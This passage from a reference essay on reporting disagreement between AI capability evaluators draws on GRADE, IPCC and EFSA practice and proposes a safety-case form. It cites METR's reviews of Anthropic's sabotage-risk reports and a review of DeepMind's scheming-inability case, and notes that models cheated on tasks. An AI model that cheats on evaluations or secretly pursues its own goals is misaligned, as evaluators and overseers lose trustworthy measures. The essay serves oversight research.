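For **imprecision**, a guideline panel checks whether the confidence interval crosses the point at which its recommendation would change. If a drug is worth taking only when it prevents at least 10 deaths per 1,000 patients, an interval of 2 to 30 is too wide. Even when the interval does not cross that point, reviewers usually lower the rating if the trials together have fewer patients than one properly sized trial would need, because large effects found in small samples often shrink later.

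For **inconsistency**, reviewers look for four signs:

- The best estimates vary widely.
- The confidence intervals overlap little or not at all.
- A statistical test, normally the one based on Cochran's Q, gives a low p-value.
- I² is large.

When medical trials disagree, reviewers first look for an explanation in the patients, treatments, outcomes or methods. If a drug works in severe cases but not in mild ones, they can report two estimates instead of lowering their rating of the evidence. They may also leave the rating alone if the differences wouldn't affect the decision, for example if every trial shows a large benefit but some show a larger one. They never raise the rating for agreement between trials.

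The sample-size rule is easy to apply to capability scores. If a model's true success rate is 40% and the threshold is 55%, an evaluator would need about 86 independent attempts to have an 80% chance of showing that the model is below the threshold. If A made 10 attempts and B made 100, the nested pair has 110 in total, more than the 86 needed. Intervals like those in the overlapping pair correspond to about 44 attempts in total, and those in the disjoint pair to about 36, so both pairs would be rated down for imprecision however an analyst pooled their results.

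Readers usually see a summary table with one row per outcome, showing the effect, its interval, the amount of evidence, the certainty rating and footnotes giving the reasons for the rating. A fuller "evidence profile" has a separate column for each of the five reasons. If readers see "low certainty", they can check whether the trials were too small or contradicted each other.

Reviewers can also penalise the same disagreement twice, by lowering the rating once for a wide random-effects interval and again for inconsistency. The disjoint pair's interval, 0–88%, already reflects the gap between the scores.

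The ratings are easy to print, but trained people have to make them and may disagree. Kavanagh argued in *PLoS Medicine* in 2009 that GRADE's developers had not shown its ratings to be reliable or valid. But when Mustafa and colleagues later tested GRADE, they found that trained raters agreed more closely when they used it than when they relied on intuition, and that two raters were enough for a reliable assessment.

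AI evaluators could adopt the separate columns almost unchanged. The column for indirectness would be useful because capture-the-flag exercises differ from attacks on a power station, much as a trial's patients or outcomes can differ from the ones medical reviewers care about. The statistical signs of inconsistency would be less useful, since they reveal little when there are only two results. The starting point of "high" would need replacing, because AI testing has no equivalent of a randomised trial that reviewers trust by default.

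### The climate panel's two axes

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, rates evidence and agreement separately. Under its 2010 guidance, authors describe the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They can then state their confidence in the finding on a five-step scale from very low to very high. Confidence usually increases with stronger evidence or greater agreement.

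Confidence describes how well founded a finding is. When authors can quantify a result, they give its probability on a separate scale, on which "likely" means at least a 66% chance and "very likely" at least 90%. A finding may therefore have both a confidence label and a probability label.

When evidence is plentiful but conflicting, a report can give a range without a best estimate, as the panel's 2013 report did. It gave a likely range of 1.5–4.5°C, with high confidence, for the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The previous report, in 2007, had included a best estimate of 3°C. The 2013 report omitted one because, according to a footnote, values did not agree across studies and lines of evidence. By 2021 there was enough agreement for the panel to restore the best estimate of 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5–4°C.

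The 2021 report also presented a higher, low-confidence figure separately from its main sea-level range. The likely rise by 2100 under very high emissions was about 0.6–1.0 metres, but scientists could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres because they understand some ice-sheet processes poorly. A developer could similarly print an unusually high capability score beside the main estimate while evaluators check it.

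The scale has weaknesses. "Consistency" is part of the definition of evidence, so conflicting studies may lower a finding's rating for both evidence and agreement. The guidance lets authors assign different confidence levels to findings in the same box, and readers can't always tell why. In 2015, the risk researchers Aven and Renn criticised the panel for poorly defining its uncertainty terms and the relation between confidence and probability. Agreement can also reflect shared assumptions, and climate models often share computer code.

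The IPCC's short labels summarise judgements that take a huge amount of work. More than 200 authors wrote its 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, and the panel publishes a full set of assessments every five to seven years. AI evaluators couldn't repeat that for each model, but they could follow the 2013 report and decline to give a best estimate when one would conceal a conflict.

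### A legal duty to explain a disagreement

European food law requires the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to watch for conflicts between its scientific opinions and those of bodies doing similar work, and to share information with them early. Under the older wording of Article 30, reproduced in *Section 3 Operation* (2019), if EFSA had a substantive disagreement with another EU body or a national body, the two had to resolve it or present a joint document setting out the contentious issues and the uncertainties in the data.

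The biggest test came in 2023, when EFSA cut its tolerable daily intake for bisphenol A, a chemical used in some plastics and packaging. The tolerable daily intake is the amount a person could consume every day for life without harm. EFSA lowered it from 4,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight to 0.2, while the German Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) calculated 200. BeverageDaily's *‘Bisphenol A in food is a health risk’* (2023) notes that the BfR's figure is 20 times lower than EFSA's old limit and 1,000 times higher than its new one. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which deals with traces of the chemical in medicines, also rejected EFSA's new figure.

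EFSA based its limit on results from mice whose mothers had received bisphenol A while pregnant. The young mice had a higher percentage of Th17 cells, a type of immune cell, in their spleens. In the joint report with EFSA, EMA (2023) accepted that result but not EFSA's conclusion about human health.

| Question | EFSA | EMA |
|---|---|---|
| Did Th17 cells increase in the mice? | Yes | Yes |
| When does an early biological change count as harm? | When the evidence as a whole links it to disease | When direct evidence shows that it leads to disease |
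| Which studies count? | Academic and standard regulatory studies, assessed under a protocol fixed in advance | Mainly standard regulatory studies, with other robust work in support |
| What is the limit for? | Lifelong exposure of the whole population through food | Doses that are harmless to patients |

The agencies had met in November 2022 to look for common ground, but concluded that they could not converge because their guidelines gave them different purposes, methods and definitions of harm. In the terms used for AI testing, much of the conflict was about the estimand, so data from more mice would not have settled what EMA counts as sufficient evidence.

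The joint report does not give each difference's contribution to the gap, but the BfR partly does so in its own account. It says that EFSA calculated the conversion from mice to humans from a study with only one or two animals, measured over one hour instead of 24, and that this alone made the limit 10 to 100 times too low. If that is right, the other differences account for the remaining factor of 10 to 100. The BfR also says that the mice lived in polycarbonate cages, which can release bisphenol A, so nobody knows their true dose. These are one side's estimates, but a reader can use them to decide which part of the calculation to examine first.

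The dispute had drawbacks. Terra Daily called it a "rare public rift" between two EU agencies, and the trade association Plastics Europe complained that EFSA had not taken enough account of its critics' views. Having several bodies assess the same substance also wastes resources and sometimes produces inconsistent results, according to a document on EU Monitor about reforming chemical assessments. The conflict was still unresolved in December 2024, but it did not stop the European Commission from banning bisphenol A that month from most materials that touch food.

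Lawmakers have since strengthened the duty to explain. The version of the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002) in force since January 2026 requires the joint report to give the reasons for a disagreement, including differences of method. Jutta Paulus, a member of the European Parliament, proposed a six-month deadline in *Amendments of Jutta PAULUS related to 2023/0455(COD)*, but the final law sets no deadline.

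A joint report can take less time than that. In an earlier dispute over bisphenol A, the Commission asked EFSA on 5 October 2011 about possible conflicts with the French agency ANSES. EFSA and ANSES (2011) agreed a joint report eight weeks later, on 30 November, but it did not end the conflict. EFSA's public list, *Cases of potential scientific divergence* (2018), marks that case "Confirmed" and the other three of its first four entries "Solved".

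For AI evaluators, the joint report is probably the easiest of these practices to copy. Two teams could list what they agree on, where their methods differ and how each difference affected the score, which they would find by rerunning some tests. They would need a firm deadline, since a report that arrives after the next model is of little use to the board. They would also need permission to publish, which a developer's contract may not give them.

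The same law requires a company that wants EFSA to assess a product to notify it of the studies it commissions to support the application. Laboratories in the EU that carry out those studies must notify EFSA too. If the company leaves out a notified study without a valid reason, the application is invalid. The company can resubmit with the study included, but EFSA then waits six months before assessing whether the new application is valid. A similar register for AI evaluations would make selective reporting much harder, provided that evaluators also reported to it.

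When there is serious controversy or results conflict, the Commission can also ask EFSA to commission new studies to verify the evidence. An AI regulator could use a similar power to pay for a third measurement by an evaluator the developer did not choose.

### The three invented pairs under each practice

The next table applies the four practices to the pairs of intervals used throughout. The seismic row uses the equal-weight linear pool figures given above. The ratings in the next two rows are judgements, and other reviewers might choose different ones.

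| Practice | Nested | Overlapping | Disjoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic committee | 15–65%, with both curves shown | 13–67%, with both curves shown | 2–86%, with both curves shown |
| GRADE | No reduction | Reduced for imprecision | Reduced for imprecision and inconsistency |
| Climate panel | Medium evidence, high agreement | Limited evidence, medium agreement | Limited evidence, low agreement |
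| Joint report | Probably not needed | Needed if the methods differ | Needed |

The nested and overlapping pairs look almost the same in the seismic summary, so a reader would have to look at the separate curves to tell them apart. GRADE and the climate panel's labels do distinguish them, but neither shows that B put the model above the threshold in the disjoint pair. A label such as "low agreement" therefore has to appear beside the scores.

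The nested pair is harder to classify if A's interval is wider only because A distrusted the grader. GRADE's tests would show no inconsistency, and a climate author might still write "high agreement". A joint report would be more likely to reveal A's distrust, because A would have to explain the wider interval.

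## What should the safety case print?

Neither the European Union's code of practice for advanced AI models nor OpenAI's guidance for outside evaluators covers what to do when evaluators disagree. When they do, a safety case can print each evaluator's result separately, along with the size of the difference, its cause if known, and its effect on the safety claim.

### What developers have to report now

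The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers companies a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter is for makers of the most capable models. The people who led the drafting assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. Signatories agree to give the EU's AI Office a "Model Report", which does much the same job as a safety case.

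Companies that sign must use qualified outside evaluators unless the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed, or they search early and find nobody suitable. If they find nobody, they must allow for the extra uncertainty. The Model Report has to include:

- all the test results that matter for understanding the risk, with the methods of elicitation and scoring
- at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test
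- the outside evaluators' available reports, which the company can attach without endorsing them
- whether and how the evaluators' input affected the decision to go ahead.

The Code is vaguer about uncertainty. Companies must leave a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and for how accurate similar assessments have been. The Code includes large samples and significance tests only as examples of how to show that an evaluation is sound. Companies don't have to print an uncertainty interval, and they can express an overall risk estimate as a single word, such as "moderate". A company with the disjoint pair of results could apparently attach both reports, describe how it used them, and never point out that the ranges don't overlap.

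OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) is more specific about test conditions. OpenAI asks evaluators to state which claim they are testing and to describe the tasks, the model's settings, the harness, the budget, and their checks for problems such as cheating and refusals. The playbook gives examples of how much these details matter. METR's estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 when METR discounted successes that came from cheating. On AISI's simulated networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and scores were still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI says evaluators should call such a score a lower bound.

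The list of recommended details does not include uncertainty intervals, funding or a comparison with other evaluators' results. But OpenAI also asks capability evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models in Codex, its coding tool. If they all did, readers could compare scores from the same set-up and see how much each evaluator's own harness changed the result. However, a flaw in Codex would affect every baseline.

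*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a standard report that covers an audit's scope, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations, and gives the audit one of four levels of assurance. The lowest level, AAL-1, matches the best current practice, in which auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at either of the top two levels. The level shows how much the auditor was able to check. An interval is still needed, because an auditor with excellent access can still make too few attempts.

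### Dissent in print

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the clearest published examples of an outside body disagreeing with a developer. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and published both reviews with an appendix on the differences between them. Its review of the second version has separate headings for the adequacy of the information, the rigour of the analysis and "areas of disagreement".

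METR dissented more sharply in its review of another Anthropic report, which argued that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument for it, which relied partly on a survey of Anthropic staff about their use of the model. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk, and noticed that Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a "no". It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

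METR also reviewed Anthropic's planned changes. METR's updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) still finds that the report doesn't adequately support its conclusion. METR published both versions of the review and recommends the original, which shows what METR thought before Anthropic revised anything.

A box marked "agrees" or "disagrees" would have hidden METR's main point. An evaluator needs room to say separately whether the conclusion is right and whether the printed evidence supports it. These reviews are a limited model for reporting disagreement about a capability score, since METR had no competing measurement to print.

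Such reviews also depend on someone requesting them. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, could request an external review of the company's August 2026 report but had not done so.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) found similar weaknesses in Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. DeepMind claimed that a model would need the stealth of a top human expert to cause such harm. The reviewers pointed to the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, when one faulty software update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any stealth. They also found that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", and they couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case when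 deciding to deploy the model.

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that the safety claims with the greatest consequences are often the hardest to check. Developers' documents typically give scores, summaries or selected examples, but too little material for anyone to rerun the tests. Even for Claude Mythos Preview, which had a public technical report and independent evaluations, Anthropic redacted key sections of the risk report. When a system card gives the developer's score and a different one from an outside evaluator, the reader usually can't tell whether the two tested the same thing.

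### A format for reporting disagreement

The following format is this reference's own synthesis, and no regulator or developer has adopted it. It has seven parts:

1. **Evaluators.** A table gives each evaluator one row, which covers the estimand, model version, access, elicitation effort, interval and its meaning, funding, and any materials shared with other evaluators.
2. **Chart.** All the evaluators' intervals appear on one axis, with the capability threshold marked.
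3. **Imprecision and disagreement.** These get separate lines.
4. **Cause.** Each difference has an established cause or the word "unexplained".
5. **Pooled result.** The developer names the pooling rule and prints the result of at least one other rule beside it.
6. **Dissent.** Every evaluator may add up to 100 words that the developer can't edit.
7. **Effect on the safety claim.** The developer states whether the claim still stands, and what would change that.

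The developer would assemble the form, but each evaluator would write its own row and approve the line about causes.

To describe access, evaluators could use the three levels proposed by Charnock and colleagues. At AL1, the evaluator can only query the model and gets minimal information about it. AL2 adds some access to the model's internal workings and substantial information about it, and AL3 gives full access, including fine-tuning. The safety case should also state how many days each evaluator had with the model, because readers can't infer this from a score. For example, Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

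### The disjoint pair, filled in

In the disjoint pair, A reports 0–30% and B reports 40–90%, supposedly under the same conditions. Suppose that filling in the form reveals that A's harness discards the oldest text when a run gets long, while B's summarises it, a difference neither had recorded. All the details in this example are invented.

| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimand | Success rate in one attempt per task, 2.5 million tokens | Same |
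| Model version | Checkpoint 4, safeguards off | Same |
| Access | AL1, 15 business days | AL1, 15 business days |
| Elicitation | Own harness, discards old text, 2 days of tuning | Own harness, summarises old text, 10 days of tuning |
| Attempts | About 22 | About 14 |
| Best estimate and 95% confidence interval | 15% (0–30%) | 65% (40–90%) |
| Interval covers | Luck and choice of tasks | Same |
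| Funding | Fee from the developer | Government grant |
| Shared materials | Task set and grading program | Same |

With only two evaluators, the table is easier to read turned on its side, as here. The chart would look like this, with "o" marking each best estimate:

```
                         | threshold (55%)
A  [-----o-----]         |
B                  [-----|---o---------]
   0   10  20  30  40  50  60  70  80  90  100%
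```

A pooled interval shouldn't appear on the chart, because a bar for the linear pool's 2–86% would hide the gap between A and B.

| Part of the form | Entry |
|---|---|
| Imprecision | Margins of error are 15 points for A and 25 for B. |
| Disagreement | The best estimates are 50 points apart (95% interval 21 to 79). Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 1,000 times. |
| Cause | Unexplained. The harnesses differ, but neither evaluator has tried the other's. |
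| Pooled result | Linear pool with equal weights: 2–86%. Inverse-variance weighting: 15–41%. |
| A's dissent | "B has not yet checked its successful runs for leaked answers. We would not rely on 65% until it has." |
| B's dissent | "A's harness loses information that the model needs in long tasks. A's score is a lower bound." |
| Effect on the claim | The claim that the success rate is below 55% is unsupported. The developer will apply the safeguards required above the threshold until the evaluators have exchanged harnesses and checked the transcripts. |

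The cause is still "unexplained" because a recorded difference may not have caused the disagreement. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on its simulated networks when the harness condensed long runs. This makes B's explanation plausible, but OpenAI tested a different model on different tasks.

Exchanging harnesses could settle much of this quickly. Suppose A makes 14 attempts with B's harness. A has about a 92% chance of at least seven successes if the true success rate with that harness is 65%, but only about a 0.2% chance if it is 15%. Seven or more successes would be strong evidence that the harness explains the gap, as long as the attempts are independent. If the transcripts showed no cheating, the developer would change the cause to "A's harness" and mark the claim as false. If B's successes turned out to depend on leaked answers, B would have to rescore its runs and might then find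 that the claim holds.

When the developer updates the form, it should keep the old entries, with dates. Otherwise a reader couldn't tell that the evaluators ever disagreed. The form also needs an expiry condition. The EU Code requires companies to describe foreseeable conditions under which their justification would fail, and *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends withdrawing findings automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold. A new checkpoint or a better harness would be enough to make this form expire.

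### One sentence for the summary

Many readers will see only the summary, so it needs a sentence that preserves the disagreement. For the three pairs, it might read:

| Pair | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Nested | "Both evaluators put the success rate at 40%, but A made only 10 attempts, so its range (10–70%) crosses the 55% threshold while B's (30–50%) does not, and the safety claim rests mainly on B's result." |
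| Overlapping | "A puts the success rate at 30% (10–50%) and B at 50% (30–70%), a gap that could be due to chance, but B's range crosses the 55% threshold and the safety claim is not yet secure." |
| Disjoint | "A puts the success rate at 15% (0–30%) and B at 65% (40–90%), on opposite sides of the 55% threshold, and because nobody has explained the gap, the safety claim is unsupported." |

The sentence reporting the nested ranges has to explain why A's range is wider, since most people in Smithson's experiment saw nested ranges as a disagreement. If A had widened its range because it distrusted the grader, the sentence should give that reason instead.

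None of the sentences contains a pooled figure. A developer could add one to the sentence about the nested pair without misleading anyone, because most pooling rules keep that pair centred on 40%. In the sentence about the disjoint pair, a pooled figure would distract from the most important fact, which is that the two evaluators' ranges don't overlap.

### Which parts rest on evidence

The table of conditions has the best support, from the 2024 joint exercise and the tests with different harnesses. The arithmetic of pooling supports naming the pooling rule and reporting imprecision and disagreement on separate lines. Experiments on readers support the same choices, but their participants weren't safety reviewers, and nobody has tested this chart or the whole form.

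The rest is mostly judgement. METR's reviews show that published dissent is possible, but not that it leads to better decisions. A reader needs to know who paid for a test, even though nobody has measured how much funding changes capability scores. The 100-word limit is arbitrary. If the developer bears the burden of proof, an unexplained gap counts as a failure to support the claim, but someone more worried about false alarms might choose a different rule.

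### Objections

Barrett and colleagues' review of DeepMind's safety case took six people one day a week for three months, or about four person-months. Few developers will wait that long for a review of one score. But a competent evaluator already has the facts needed to fill in most of the form. The transcript checks and the exchange of harnesses take the most work, and a developer could reserve these for gaps that might change the decision. If A reported 2–6% and B reported 10–14%, the gap would be real, but both scores would be far below a 55% threshold, so a line noting the gap would be enough.

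A form full of numbers can make weak evidence look exact. This form therefore rounds scores to whole percentage points and leaves out τ, which can't be estimated reliably from two evaluators. Developers also shouldn't invent numbers to fill a box. Barrett and colleagues found that a formal method of weighing evidence made them examine it more carefully, but that the resulting figures weren't directly useful.

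The threshold may be the least exact number on the chart. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* assessed 12 company safety policies, and all of them scored below 25% for defining how much risk the company would tolerate. Their thresholds often depend on words such as "severe", with no measurable condition. The developer should draw the line before seeing the scores. If its policy has no numerical threshold, it should also print the policy's wording beside the chart and explain how it chose the line.

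Evaluators who know that a gap between their results will be published may try to avoid one. Evaluator A might widen its interval after hearing B's score, or B might quietly drop its best harness. To prevent this, both should submit their results and methods to a third party before either sees the other's. They could still revise their results later, but the original figures would stay on the form.

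The developer can also put pressure on evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* would let companies correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions, and Barrett and colleagues gave DeepMind a chance to comment on their draft. Companies that sign the EU Code can't retaliate legally or technically against outside evaluators who test models after release and follow certain rules, and they normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. But the Code doesn't require a company to hire the same evaluator again, so an evaluator that depends on a developer's fees may still fear losing the next contract. This is another reason for the safety case to print who paid the evaluator.

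Publishing some details would help attackers. A description of B's harness might show a criminal how to get more out of the model, and the hacking tasks may contain working exploits. Developers also have commercial secrets to protect. But very little of the form depends on such details, so most of it can be printed with them redacted.

### What a redacted version can keep

| Part of the form | Public version | For reviewers only |
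|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Field, number and rough difficulty | Task text, targets and solutions |
| Elicitation | Budget, days of tuning, whether the harnesses differed | Prompts and harness code |
| Intervals | Exact figures, or their position relative to the threshold | Exact figures and logs |
| Disagreement | Size of the gap, or whether the ranges overlap | Full statistical comparison |
| Cause | General category, such as "harness", or "unexplained" | Technical explanation |
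| Dissent | Text with any removals marked | Full text |
| Funding | Everything | Nothing |
| Effect on the claim | Everything except hazardous details | Hazardous details |

Even if the scores were too sensitive to publish, the developer could write, "A's range is below the threshold, B's crosses it, and the two do not overlap." Readers would still learn that the evaluators disagreed in a way that could change the decision.

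Readers also need to know whether redactions removed anything important. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Evaluators should write this statement themselves, because the developer may have reasons to play down what it removed. To write it, they need to see the redacted and unredacted versions, as METR did for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

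Regulators can receive more information than the public does. Under the EU Code, the AI Office gets the Model Report without redactions, except those required by national security law. The company has to publish only a summary, and only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

Some evidence may be too dangerous to show even to outside reviewers in confidence. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that researchers could still mention such evidence in a paper, but not use it to claim that a model is below a threshold or ready for release. In a safety case, that rule would stop a developer from relying on A's reassuring score if nobody outside the company could examine it. If B's high score is the secret one, the developer should still count it against the claim while the evaluators investigate why the scores differ, because the developer has the burden of proof.
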